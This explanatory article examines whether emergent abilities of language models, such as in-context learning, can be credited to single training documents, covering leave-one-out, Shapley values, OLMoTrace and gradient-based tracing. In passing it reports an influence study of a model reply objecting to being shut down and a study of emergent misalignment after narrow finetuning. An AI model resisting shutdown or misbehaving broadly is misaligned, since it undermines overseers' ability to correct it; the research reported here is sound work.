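# Can the Emergent Capabilities of Language Models Be Attributed to Individual Training Documents?

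## Emergent abilities, training documents and the question of attribution

Training data attribution tries to identify which parts of a language model's training data shaped a given behaviour. A language model is a program that continues text, and most of its abilities come from the text its developers trained it on. An attribution method gives each training example a score for how much it raised or lowered the chance of the behaviour. For some behaviours the idea is easy to grasp. If a model can name the capital of Mongolia, some of its training documents presumably state it. Other abilities have no such obvious source. Many models can learn a new task from two or three examples in a request, but no single training document explains how to do this. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Whether a single document's score means anything for these abilities is an open question, and the answer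 depends on how models learn from text.

### How a language model learns from documents

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from those before it. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

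At every position the model spreads probability over all the tokens that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. For a stretch of text with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, and parameters w, the total is

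loss(w) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁; w)

and pretraining is a search for parameters that make this sum small over the whole corpus.

At each training step, the software takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure doesn't record which document caused which change. Each step combines the gradients of everything in the batch and starts from parameters that all the earlier steps have altered.

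Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, which lets researchers compare a model with earlier versions of itself. The training software sets the initial parameters at random and shuffles the text, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs on the same corpus with different seeds end with different parameters and sometimes different abilities.

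*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents. Web pages supply 76 percent of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14 percent, computer code about 7 percent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. The average document has about 1,500 tokens. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 models was trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, so a document of average length made up less than a two-thousandth of one batch, and the training run had more than a million steps.

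The web portion started as 252.6 billion pages. Filters cut it to under 39 billion, two thirds of which were exact copies of other pages. The developers removed the copies and most near-copies, then repeated some of the best material. A "document" in the finished corpus is therefore partly the product of cleaning decisions. The model also processes text in fixed windows of 8,192 tokens, which may not match document boundaries. Attribution studies therefore score different units, with some using whole documents and others using fixed-length blocks or single sentences.

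### Learning a task from a prompt

A prompt is the text a user gives a model to continue. Here is a short one:

bread → pain, cheese → fromage, water →

A capable model continues with "eau", although the prompt mentions neither French nor translation. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning, and it is also known as in-context learning. The model sees a few demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, and then completes a new case with no update to its weights. They found that larger models made better use of the demonstrations. On the simple task of removing stray symbols from a word, each added example helped a large model much more than a small one.

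The origin of this ability is puzzling because ordinary prose looks little like such a prompt. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a series of one-line film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", with a paragraph about infant mortality in Gaza. Pretraining data consists overwhelmingly of the second kind of text. The Olmo 3 developers also held back question-and-answer pairs and chat-style data for later, much smaller stages of training.

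Natural text contains some lists of this kind, such as bilingual glossaries, and Brown and colleagues noted that a single passage sometimes contains several instances of the same small task. Chen and colleagues suspected that a looser resemblance, between phrases in a passage that share a template, contributes to the ability, and they tested this by training models on altered text. Azizian and Hasan (2026) still describe the conditions under which the ability arises as "poorly understood" in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*.

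Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it encountered in training. The answer affects which documents could be credited with the ability. If the model recognises translation, texts that pair English with French words are the natural candidates for the prompt above, and each task has its own set of sources. If it instead uses a general procedure for continuing patterns, far more of the corpus could have contributed.

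### Induction heads

Researchers understand one such procedure in detail. Almost all current language models are transformers, layered networks that contain attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns weights to earlier positions and copies information from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that complete the pattern A B … A with B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head raises the probability of "sat".

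The mechanism has two steps. First, a head in an earlier layer copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of B contains information about A. When A appears again, the induction head in a later layer gives high weight to positions where the copied information matches the current token. It finds B this way and makes B more likely as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because the position of B has no information to match with the second A until the first step copies it there.

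The rule works whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where remembering particular phrases doesn't help. They also found heads that worked with approximate matches, such as a word and its counterpart in another language, which brings the mechanism closer to the translation prompt. In their models, the heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Experiments support the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

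### Two senses of "emergent"

In one usage, an ability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it directly. Azizian and Hasan use the word this way for abilities that arise from minimising prediction error, without explicit supervision on the task. Such abilities make it hard to choose candidate documents for attribution. Someone tracing a fact can search for the names in it, but pattern-following has no phrase to search for, and almost every document repeats something. Researchers must also express the ability as a number, such as accuracy on a set of prompts, before they can score any document's contribution to it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it.

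In the other usage, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers also apply the word to abilities that early training checkpoints lack and later ones have. Some argue that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the choice of metric; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. A small model and a large one can train on the same documents, and only the large one gains the ability, so the documents cannot be the whole explanation. For this kind of emergence, that is a greater difficulty than finding candidate documents.

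Whether and when a small model learns an ability can vary between training runs with different random seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the open Pythia models, with ten runs from different seeds at each size. In one test, the model is given a sequence that counts from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and should predict 9. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Among the smaller models, some runs never learned the task, and the successful ones learned it at widely different points in training. When the researchers imposed attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint on the checkpoint before it, patterns from a handful of heads recovered most of the missing performance.

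Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe the same thing statistically in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At a given size, runs can fall into two clusters, successes and failures, and greater size improves the odds of success. This means that near the threshold, the same corpus can be enough under one random seed and not under another, so a document's credit for the ability depends on the seed. Before the jump, the model performs at or near chance, which Matlin and colleagues warn leaves attribution methods little to measure. There is also no obvious reason to credit the batch just before the jump more than the many thousands before it.

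### From a stated fact to a general ability

If exactly three documents in a corpus give the year a small town's library opened, a model that reliably gives the year must have learned it from at least one of them. A model trained without any of the three could give the year only by chance. In this case, it makes sense to credit individual documents. The ability to continue A B … A with B is the opposite case. Billions of documents contain a recurring name or a refrain, and nearly any of them could replace another.

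Real cases fall between these two. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how a model's output would shift if one training sequence had slightly more weight, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using", the sequences with high estimated influence contained the answer, the Consumer Price Index, as was often the case for simple factual prompts. For a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the most influential sequence for the largest model was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The scene matched the reply in theme but shared few words with it. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". The kind of text with the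 most estimated influence can therefore change with the size of the model.

Facts don't fit the library example neatly either. Matlin and colleagues cite work on tracing facts in which influential examples did not contain the fact but made the answer more likely by strengthening general expectations about the people or relations involved.

### Why it matters who gets the credit

Developers choose their models' training data, and mistakes are expensive. Training and evaluating the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which *Olmo 3* estimates cost $2.75 million, so nobody can repeat the process to test each of several billion documents. Reliable attribution scores would be a cheaper guide. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should yield a lasting result, a property that explains why certain documents helped, because a ranking of documents is useful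 only for the training run that produced it. They add that text that helped to form an ability may be of little use once the model has it.

The question of attribution also arises in deciding how to pay authors. STIM, the Swedish music rights society, has an AI licence that pays equally for every work used in training. For the music a system generates, STIM plans to pay according to which works influenced the result, and to use another method where attribution proves unreliable. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes choosing each musician's type of contract according to how accurately a platform can trace its output. By contrast, the $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic works out at about $3,100 per title, according to Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*. Paying per title doesn't require a theory of how works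 influence output, but paying royalties does, and such a theory is much easier to imagine for a recognisable melody than for a general grasp of harmony.

Attribution might also help remove unwanted abilities by identifying the text to leave out of training. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who ranked documents by their estimated influence on toxic output in a small Pythia model. Dropping the top 10 percent of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10 percent. Dropping half cut it by 33 percent but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing small clusters of tokens during training reduced toxicity at least fourfold with little harm to fluency. The influence estimates therefore held useful information, but the document was the wrong unit to act on in this case.

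Often nobody has tested whether a model retrained without the suspected documents would still show the emergent behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that misbehave widely after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, and identifies documents that strongly activate the internal features involved. The researchers searched a substitute corpus because the models' own training corpus was not public, and they lacked the resources to retrain without the documents they found. Their results identify a kind of text that may contribute to the misbehavior, but it remains unknown whether filtering out that text would help.

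### The whole corpus or a small share of it

An ability such as pattern-following may come from the corpus as a whole, with vast numbers of documents pushing the parameters in much the same direction and no single one mattering. The influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues lend this some support. On their scale, a score of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the model's whole response by about 2.7. Across the eight responses they plotted for the largest model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. They concluded that the responses drew on "the collective contributions of many training examples".

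The same paper also contains some evidence for the opposite expectation, that a small share of the data has most of the influence. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the prompt. Grosse and colleagues called this a crude measure because it ignores negative influence, and suspected that it understated the concentration. Practical experience also supports this expectation. Question-and-answer data had an outsized effect on test results, which was one reason the Olmo 3 developers kept it out of the first stage of training.

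Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the influence study for general readers, places the truth "in between". The two views are easier to reconcile than they sound, because 1 percent of a corpus like Olmo 3's is still some 39 million documents. They differ over what would happen if the high-scoring share were removed. If the ability depends on the corpus as a whole, the remaining text should make up for most of the loss. If it depends especially on that share, the ability should weaken far more than it would after a random cut of the same size.

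## What it would mean for one document to cause an ability

If a model lacks an ability after its developers leave some documents out of training, those documents presumably contributed to the ability. Measuring the contribution of a single document is harder. Researchers have defined that contribution in at least four ways, and a document can get full credit under one definition and none under another.

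In all the definitions, D is the whole corpus, n is the number of documents in it, and S is any subset of those documents. v(S) is the score that a model trained only on S gets on a test of the ability, and v(∅) is the score of an untrained model. In most of the small examples below, v is 1 if the model has the ability and 0 if it doesn't.

### Taking a document away

The leave-one-out effect of document i is the drop in the test result when developers train the model again without it:

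v(D) − v(D∖i)

Here D∖i is the corpus without document i. Studies that measure loss usually reverse the subtraction because a lower loss is better. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this leave-one-out comparison to regression work in which statisticians dropped one data point at a time to find outliers.

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) uses four chairs to show how much one data point can matter. Three weigh between 8.5 and 9.5 kilograms and stand 85 to 95 centimetres high, and the fourth weighs 3 kilograms and stands 60 centimetres high. A line fitted to all four rises by about 5 centimetres per kilogram and predicts a height of 95 centimetres for a 10-kilogram chair. Without the small chair, the line rises by 10 centimetres per kilogram and the predicted height is 100 centimetres.

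*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, still starts from this definition. Measuring the effect of each of n documents takes n + 1 training runs, so most methods estimate it with a formula instead.

Removing one document from a neural network's shuffled training corpus can move every later document to a different place, so the runs with and without it differ in much more than one document. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method, avoided this by deleting the example from its own batch, leaving seven examples instead of eight, and keeping all other batches the same. Both runs also started from the same initial parameters.

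With the seed fixed like this, the leave-one-out effect describes one particular model. The second definition averages it over many seeds s:

average over s of [v(D, s) − v(D∖i, s)]

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls this the mean influence, which describes the training procedure in general. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) argues that people often want to know about a specific model, while earlier attribution methods describe only the training procedure. It adds that the differences between two runs on the same corpus are "fundamentally unattributable to data", so without a fixed seed even a perfect method could predict only averages.

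For an ability that some runs acquire and others don't, the averaged effect is a change in the probability of acquiring it. If 70 percent of runs acquire the ability with the document and 69 percent without it, the effect is 0.01, although removing the document doesn't make any individual model one percent less able. The average also may not show a change in how much runs differ. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

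### Adding a document

The third definition starts from a smaller corpus S and adds the document to it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Researchers usually average this over many random choices of S. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a version, proposed by Feldman and Zhang, that trains many models, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and compares those trained on a given example with those that were not. Each run provides evidence about every example, so the method needs far fewer runs than leaving out one example at a time. But the answer depends on the size of S. An English–French glossary could teach a lot to a model trained on little French but almost nothing to one trained on plenty.

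The Shapley value, the fourth definition, deals with this by averaging over all sizes. Imagine putting the documents in a random order and training a new model each time one more document joins. A document's marginal effect is the change in the test result when it joins the documents ahead of it. Its Shapley value is the average of that marginal effect over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(documents before i, and i) − v(documents before i)]

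with one term in the sum for each order. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data under the name data Shapley. They wanted values that would be fair to the people who supply data. On their account, data that never changes the result should get nothing, and two items that always have the same effect should get the same value. If a test has several parts, an item's values for the parts should add up to its value for the whole test. The Shapley value is the only measure that meets these conditions and also divides the total, v(D) − v(∅), without remainder.

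These values can be negative. Ghorbani and Zou valued patient data from 22 British health centres by how much it helped to predict colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value. They stress that a value holds only for a given learning algorithm, test and set of other data.

Exact calculation requires training a model on every possible selection of documents. Ten documents require 1,024 models, and each additional document doubles that number. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sampled random orders in which to add the documents. Within each order, they stopped training new models once the result was close to that of a model trained on the full data set, and counted the remaining marginal effects as zero.

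### Three small corpora

Suppose a corpus has ten interchangeable documents, and a model needs any four of them to acquire an ability. Removing one document leaves nine, which is still enough, so every leave-one-out effect is 0. Removing seven leaves three, so the model doesn't acquire the ability. If the documents are added one at a time in a random order, only the fourth changes the result. Each document has a one-in-ten chance of being fourth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/10.

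Those shares poorly predict the effect of removing documents. Six documents have a combined share of 0.6, but removing six leaves the ability intact, and removing seven eliminates it. Feldman and Zhang's method would also find no effect for any single document, because a sample of seven is enough to produce the ability whether or not it includes that document. Adding a fourth document to a corpus of three, however, has the largest possible effect.

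Now suppose a corpus has two documents, A and B, and the model needs both. For example, A might contain the name of the town a bridge is in, B might contain the name of the region that town is in, and the test is to name the bridge's region. Removing either document destroys the ability, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. The two effects sum to 2, twice the effect of removing both documents.

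In another corpus of two documents, either is enough, as when two newspapers report the same fact. Removing one changes nothing, so both leave-one-out effects are 0. But the Shapley value of every document in both corpora is 1/2. If the model needs both documents, the one added second has a marginal effect of 1, and if either is enough, the one added first does. Each document is first in half the orders and second in the other half.

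What distinguishes the two cases is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

This is +1 when the model needs both documents, which makes them complementary, and −1 when either is enough, which makes them redundant. The table also includes a case with no interaction, in which each document supplies half of the result whether or not the other is present.

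| Two-document corpus | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Either enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the same throughout because, with two documents, it averages a document's effect when the other is present and its effect when the other is absent. For A, the effect when B is present is the leave-one-out effect, v(AB) − v(B), and the effect when B is absent is v(A) − v(∅). The difference between these effects is the interaction, and the Shapley value gives each document half of it. A reader who sees only the Shapley values therefore can't tell whether the documents interacted.

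Measuring by removal reverses the comparison. Removing two redundant documents together weakens the ability more than the sum of the separate removals, and removing two complementary ones weakens it less. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that for related training examples, the group's effect is generally larger than the sum of the individual effects, as one would expect from redundancy.

How two documents interact also depends on the rest of the corpus. In the ten-document example, any two documents are complementary if the model has exactly two of the others, because it needs both to reach four. They are redundant if it has exactly three of the others. With all eight others present, their interaction is zero.

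Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, proved a general version of this problem. In their example, three people supply data for a test that covers three kinds of data equally. In the first case, each person supplies a different kind. In the second, the first two people supply the same two kinds and the third supplies the remaining one. Everyone's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, but removing the second person's data lowers the test score by a third in the first case and doesn't change it in the second.

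They showed that if nothing is known about v, no rule based only on Shapley values is guaranteed to beat random guessing at picking which of two data sets would train the better model. The same holds for leave-one-out effects. This is a worst case, but they also showed that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal when a data set mixes good and faulty examples and replacing a faulty one with a good one never makes the model worse. A set of photographs, some of them mislabelled, fits that description much better than a set of documents that can replace one another.

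### The case against crediting single documents

The ten-document corpus suggests an argument that attribution to single documents is a mistake for abilities such as in-context learning:

1. To credit a document with an ability is to claim that it made a difference: without it, the model would have been less able.
2. Documents can stand in for one another.
3. So removing one document changes the ability less than a new seed does.
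4. So a single document's attribution score reports no real effect on the ability.

Each step is open to challenge, and different evidence bears on each.

### Causes that were not necessary

A document might cause an ability even if the model would otherwise have learned it from other text, because a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Suppose Holmes shoots and kills Moriarty, but Watson was also taking aim and would have killed him if Holmes had not. Holmes caused Moriarty's death, even though Moriarty would have died anyway.

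In the corpus where either document is enough, suppose the model trains on A first and learns the ability from it. By the time it reaches B, it already predicts that kind of text well, so the gradient is small and B changes the model little. Both leave-one-out effects are still 0, because the model would have learned the ability from B if A had been missing. K and Søgaard note that a method which tracks the loss at every step may credit the earlier of two similar examples more than the later one, because the model learns less from the second.

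*Data Shapley in One Training Run* develops a measure of this kind. At each training step, it divides the change in test loss among the examples in the batch, then adds up each example's shares over the run. In a test on a small language model, general text contributed relatively more early in training, and text close to the test material contributed more later. The measure describes one run and doesn't predict what would happen in a run without a given document, because every later step would start from different parameters.

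The comparison with Holmes, who fired one identifiable bullet, is also less clear for a large corpus. Each batch used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model combines the gradients of more than two thousand documents of average length, and an ability may take thousands of batches to form.

No experiment can decide whether crediting a document with an ability has to mean that the document made a difference. The relevant evidence is what people want the scores for. Developers who plan to filter out some text need to know what the model would be like without it. Knowing that the text produced an ability doesn't help them if other text would have produced it instead. A scheme for paying authors could reasonably take the opposite view and pay for the text that actually produced the ability. Baron, Beebee and colleagues, in *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?*, accept that people need something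 that comes in degrees but doubt that it has to be causation itself. They argue that the features rival theories pick out are real, and that people can appeal to whichever feature their purpose requires. On that view, there is no need to choose between the effect of removing a document and its share of the total as its one true contribution.

### Whether documents can replace one another

Whether other documents could replace a given document has to be tested, and the answer can differ between abilities. The direct evidence comes from retraining the model without whole sets of documents. If an ability survives the loss of any random tenth of the corpus but disappears when every document of one kind is removed, documents of that kind can replace one another, but other documents can't replace them. Searching for similar text can suggest possible substitutes, but it can't show that a model would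 learn the same thing from them.

It's very plausible that documents can substitute for one another when they teach the pattern A B … A, which occurs almost everywhere. It's less plausible for an ability that depends on a rare notation or a language with few speakers. The argument fails for a different reason when documents are complementary. Removing any one of them then greatly damages the ability, so leave-one-out effects assign too much credit in total.

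Hammoudeh and Lowd draw a related distinction between finding the examples that are necessary to train a model and finding a small set that is sufficient. In the corpus where either document suffices, neither is necessary. A method for finding a small sufficient set would keep only one of the two, although they are equally good.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Comparing the effect of one document with the effect of changing the seed takes many training runs with the document and many without it. Experiments on small image classifiers mostly support the claim that the seed matters more. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) found that noise from training was often much larger than the effect of a single example, though a few examples had consistent effects on particular test images.

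The effect can still be real, just as a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time is biased even though ten tosses wouldn't reveal it. *LoRIF* looked for effects of this size in a language model. It trained GPT2-small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages, then trained it again 50 times, each time leaving out a different randomly chosen passage. It repeated all of this with 50 seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. For each of 487 test passages, it ranked the 50 removals by measured effect, averaged over seeds, and compared that ranking with one based on estimated influence. The average rank correlation was 0.40. It should have been close to zero if the measured effects were only noise.

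However, each of those passages made up about a thousandth of the training data, while an average Olmo 3 document is one of 3.87 billion. The experiment also measured loss on ordinary text, which changes smoothly, rather than an ability that a model either has or lacks.

For an ability of that kind, variation between seeds can give a document an effect. If the number of the ten interchangeable documents that a model needs depends on the seed, and is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, removing one document destroys the ability only for the one seed in ten that needs them all. The leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds is then 1/10, the same as the Shapley value. If every seed needs between three and five documents, the average returns to 0. A redundant document therefore has an average effect only if some training runs have just enough documents to learn the ability.

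Such an effect may still be impossible to measure in practice. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many runs. To detect a fall in the success rate from 70 to 69 percent, with a standard error half the size of the fall, researchers would need about 17,000 independent runs on each version of the corpus. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, for many abilities, the effect of one document may be too small to measure.

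### A larger unit than the document

A group of documents can have a large effect even when single documents have none. K and Søgaard describe a classifier with two nearly identical training examples close to the line between two classes. Removing one example hardly moves the line, but removing both changes it completely. They consider it misleading to call such examples uninfluential.

In its language experiment, *LoRIF* removed 128 of 232,585 blocks of training text for each of ten test passages and retrained the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.87 on average when the removed blocks had the highest estimated influence and fell by 0.07 when they had the lowest. The choice of blocks clearly mattered, even though each group was only about 0.055% of the data.

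The right unit might be a set of near-copies, a website, or a kind of text such as bilingual glossaries. Ghorbani and Zou's definition allows for this, since a "source" can be one example or many. But the answer depends on the unit. Suppose that seven of the ten interchangeable documents come from one website and three from another, and that the model again needs any four. Only the larger site is enough by itself, so if each site is treated as one unit, the larger has a Shapley value of 1 and the smaller a value of 0. Adding up the values of the individual documents instead gives 0.7 and 0.3.

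Researchers could test a particular grouping by removing the group from the training data, retraining the model, and checking whether the ability declines more than it does when they remove random groups of the same size. They would also need a reason for grouping the documents that doesn't depend on the scores, such as evidence that the model learns the same thing from each.

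## Finding matching text compared with finding a cause

The simplest way to look for the source of a model's output is corpus tracing, which is searching the training corpus for text that matches the output. A search takes seconds and needs no retraining. But a matching document may not have helped to produce the output, and the search misses any document that did help but contains none of the output's words.

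### How OLMoTrace searches a corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that searches everything a model was trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including text from later training stages.

Reading all of this for every answer would be far too slow, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and the index keeps all the suffixes in sorted order. If the whole corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the index would be:

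- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

Suppose a model writes "the cat slept". In the sorted list, this phrase belongs between the last two entries. The entry above shares its first two words, and the entry below shares only the first. Sorting puts the closest matches next to each other, so no other entry can share more, and the longest match starting at "the" is "the cat". Each lookup takes about 40 steps, even in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

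The tool processes an answer in five steps:

1. It finds the longest match from every position in the answer and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. To find them, it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match, which gives the lowest scores to long matches with rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, or about 23 for an answer of average length.
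3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by their relevance to the user's prompt and the model's answer.

The ranking uses BM25, a standard formula from search engines that compares texts by the words they share and ignores word order. In its usual form, the score of document d is a sum over the words t in the query:

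score(d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k · (1 − b + b · |d| / average length)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length, and k and b are constants. IDF(t) is large for words that few documents contain, so rare shared words count most. Repeating a word adds less each time, and a document doesn't score higher just because it is long.

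In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with no graphics processors. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the documents from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. It rated 63 percent of the top-ranked documents and 55 percent of the top five as on topic.

The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Ai2's publicity made stronger claims. Its launch page, *OLMoTrace*, recommends the tool for understanding "why LLMs say certain things", and GeekWire quoted Ai2's chief executive as saying that it converts "a black box to a glass box". Jiacheng Liu, the paper's first author, was more careful in The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*: "We're just showing you some associations, connections between them."

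### What an exact search can establish

A match is conclusive for questions that are only about what the corpus contains. If a model writes a paragraph that also appears in a novel, the search shows whether the novel's text was in the training data. If a test question and its answer are both in the corpus, the model's score on that test may reflect memory more than skill. Liu and colleagues note the risk that the tool could make copyrighted text and personal information in the corpus easier to find, though an auditor would want to find such material.

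In their mathematical example, the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the data from a later training stage. The model could have copied that line, but a model that could do the calculation itself might well write the same line, so the match doesn't show which happened.

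A failed search rules out word-for-word copying of a long phrase, but not copying with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks a match into shorter pieces, which many unrelated programs also contain. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked.

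### Supporting an answer and producing it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "attribution". Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports the output, as a citation does, while contributive attribution finds a training source that helped produce the output.

A corroborative test compares the output with the source. The strictest version requires the source to contain the same words, while looser versions allow a paraphrase or a source that implies the output. The source doesn't have to be in the training data, and the result is the same whichever model wrote the output. A contributive test depends on the model, because it is a leave-one-out comparison between training with the source and training without it.

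Worledge and colleagues add that the comparison can use either the loss or the meaning of the answer. Suppose a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model retrained without a particular source answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the source contributed to the original answer, because the new answer does not support the original figure. If the retrained model answers "3,475,000 metres", the source made no difference to the meaning. A measure based on loss could count the source as a contributor in both cases, since the probability of the original wording may have changed each time.

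OLMoTrace applies the strictest corroborative test, but only to phrases, and a shared phrase may not support the statement it appears in. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the model for a short biography of himself. The biography included false claims that he worked at Anthropic and had co-founded another company. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different man. None of the matched documents had anything to do with Willison, so they couldn't explain the errors.

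Even when a training document supports a model's answer, the model might have given the same answer without it. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in ten documents, the most it retrieves for one match. Nobody has retrained the model with one of these documents removed, but if they did, at least nine others would remain, so the model would very probably give the same answer.

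Conversely, a document can influence an answer without containing any of its words. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) estimated which training passages most influenced a model's answers to factual prompts. For the prompt "Disneyland is named after" and the answer "Walt Disney", the passage with the highest estimated influence was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw, and mentioned neither Walt nor Disney. It may have strengthened a general expectation that places are named after people with similar names, which would make the right answer more likely.

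Some of these surprising results are mistakes. For the answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues describe such results as noise. A reader can't reliably tell an indirect influence from an error by reading the passage, so the estimates need a separate test.

### Lexical search against gradient scores

*TRAK* (2023), which introduced an earlier attribution method, describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. But researchers have usually scored methods on whether they find text that states the fact, which measures corroborative rather than contributive attribution. Chang and colleagues measured the two separately.

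Their method, TrackStar, uses gradients. One gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the model's answer more likely, and another gives the direction in which a training passage would move them. The score is high when the two directions are similar:

score(m, q) = g(m) · g(q) / (‖g(m)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

Here m is the training passage, q is the prompt with its answer, and g is the corrected gradient. The corrections stop a few parameters with large gradients from dominating, compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, and give less weight to directions that the test prompts have in common. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients stops long passages from ranking high merely because their gradients are large.

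The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They searched the whole corpus for passages relevant to 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko, a neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

The first measure, mean reciprocal rank, was how high a method ranked a passage that stated the fact, as judged by another model. It is 1 if the first passage retrieved always states the fact, and 0.5 if the first never does and the second always does. The second measure, the tail-patch score, was how much a retrieved passage affected the model. The researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged this change over the top ten passages.

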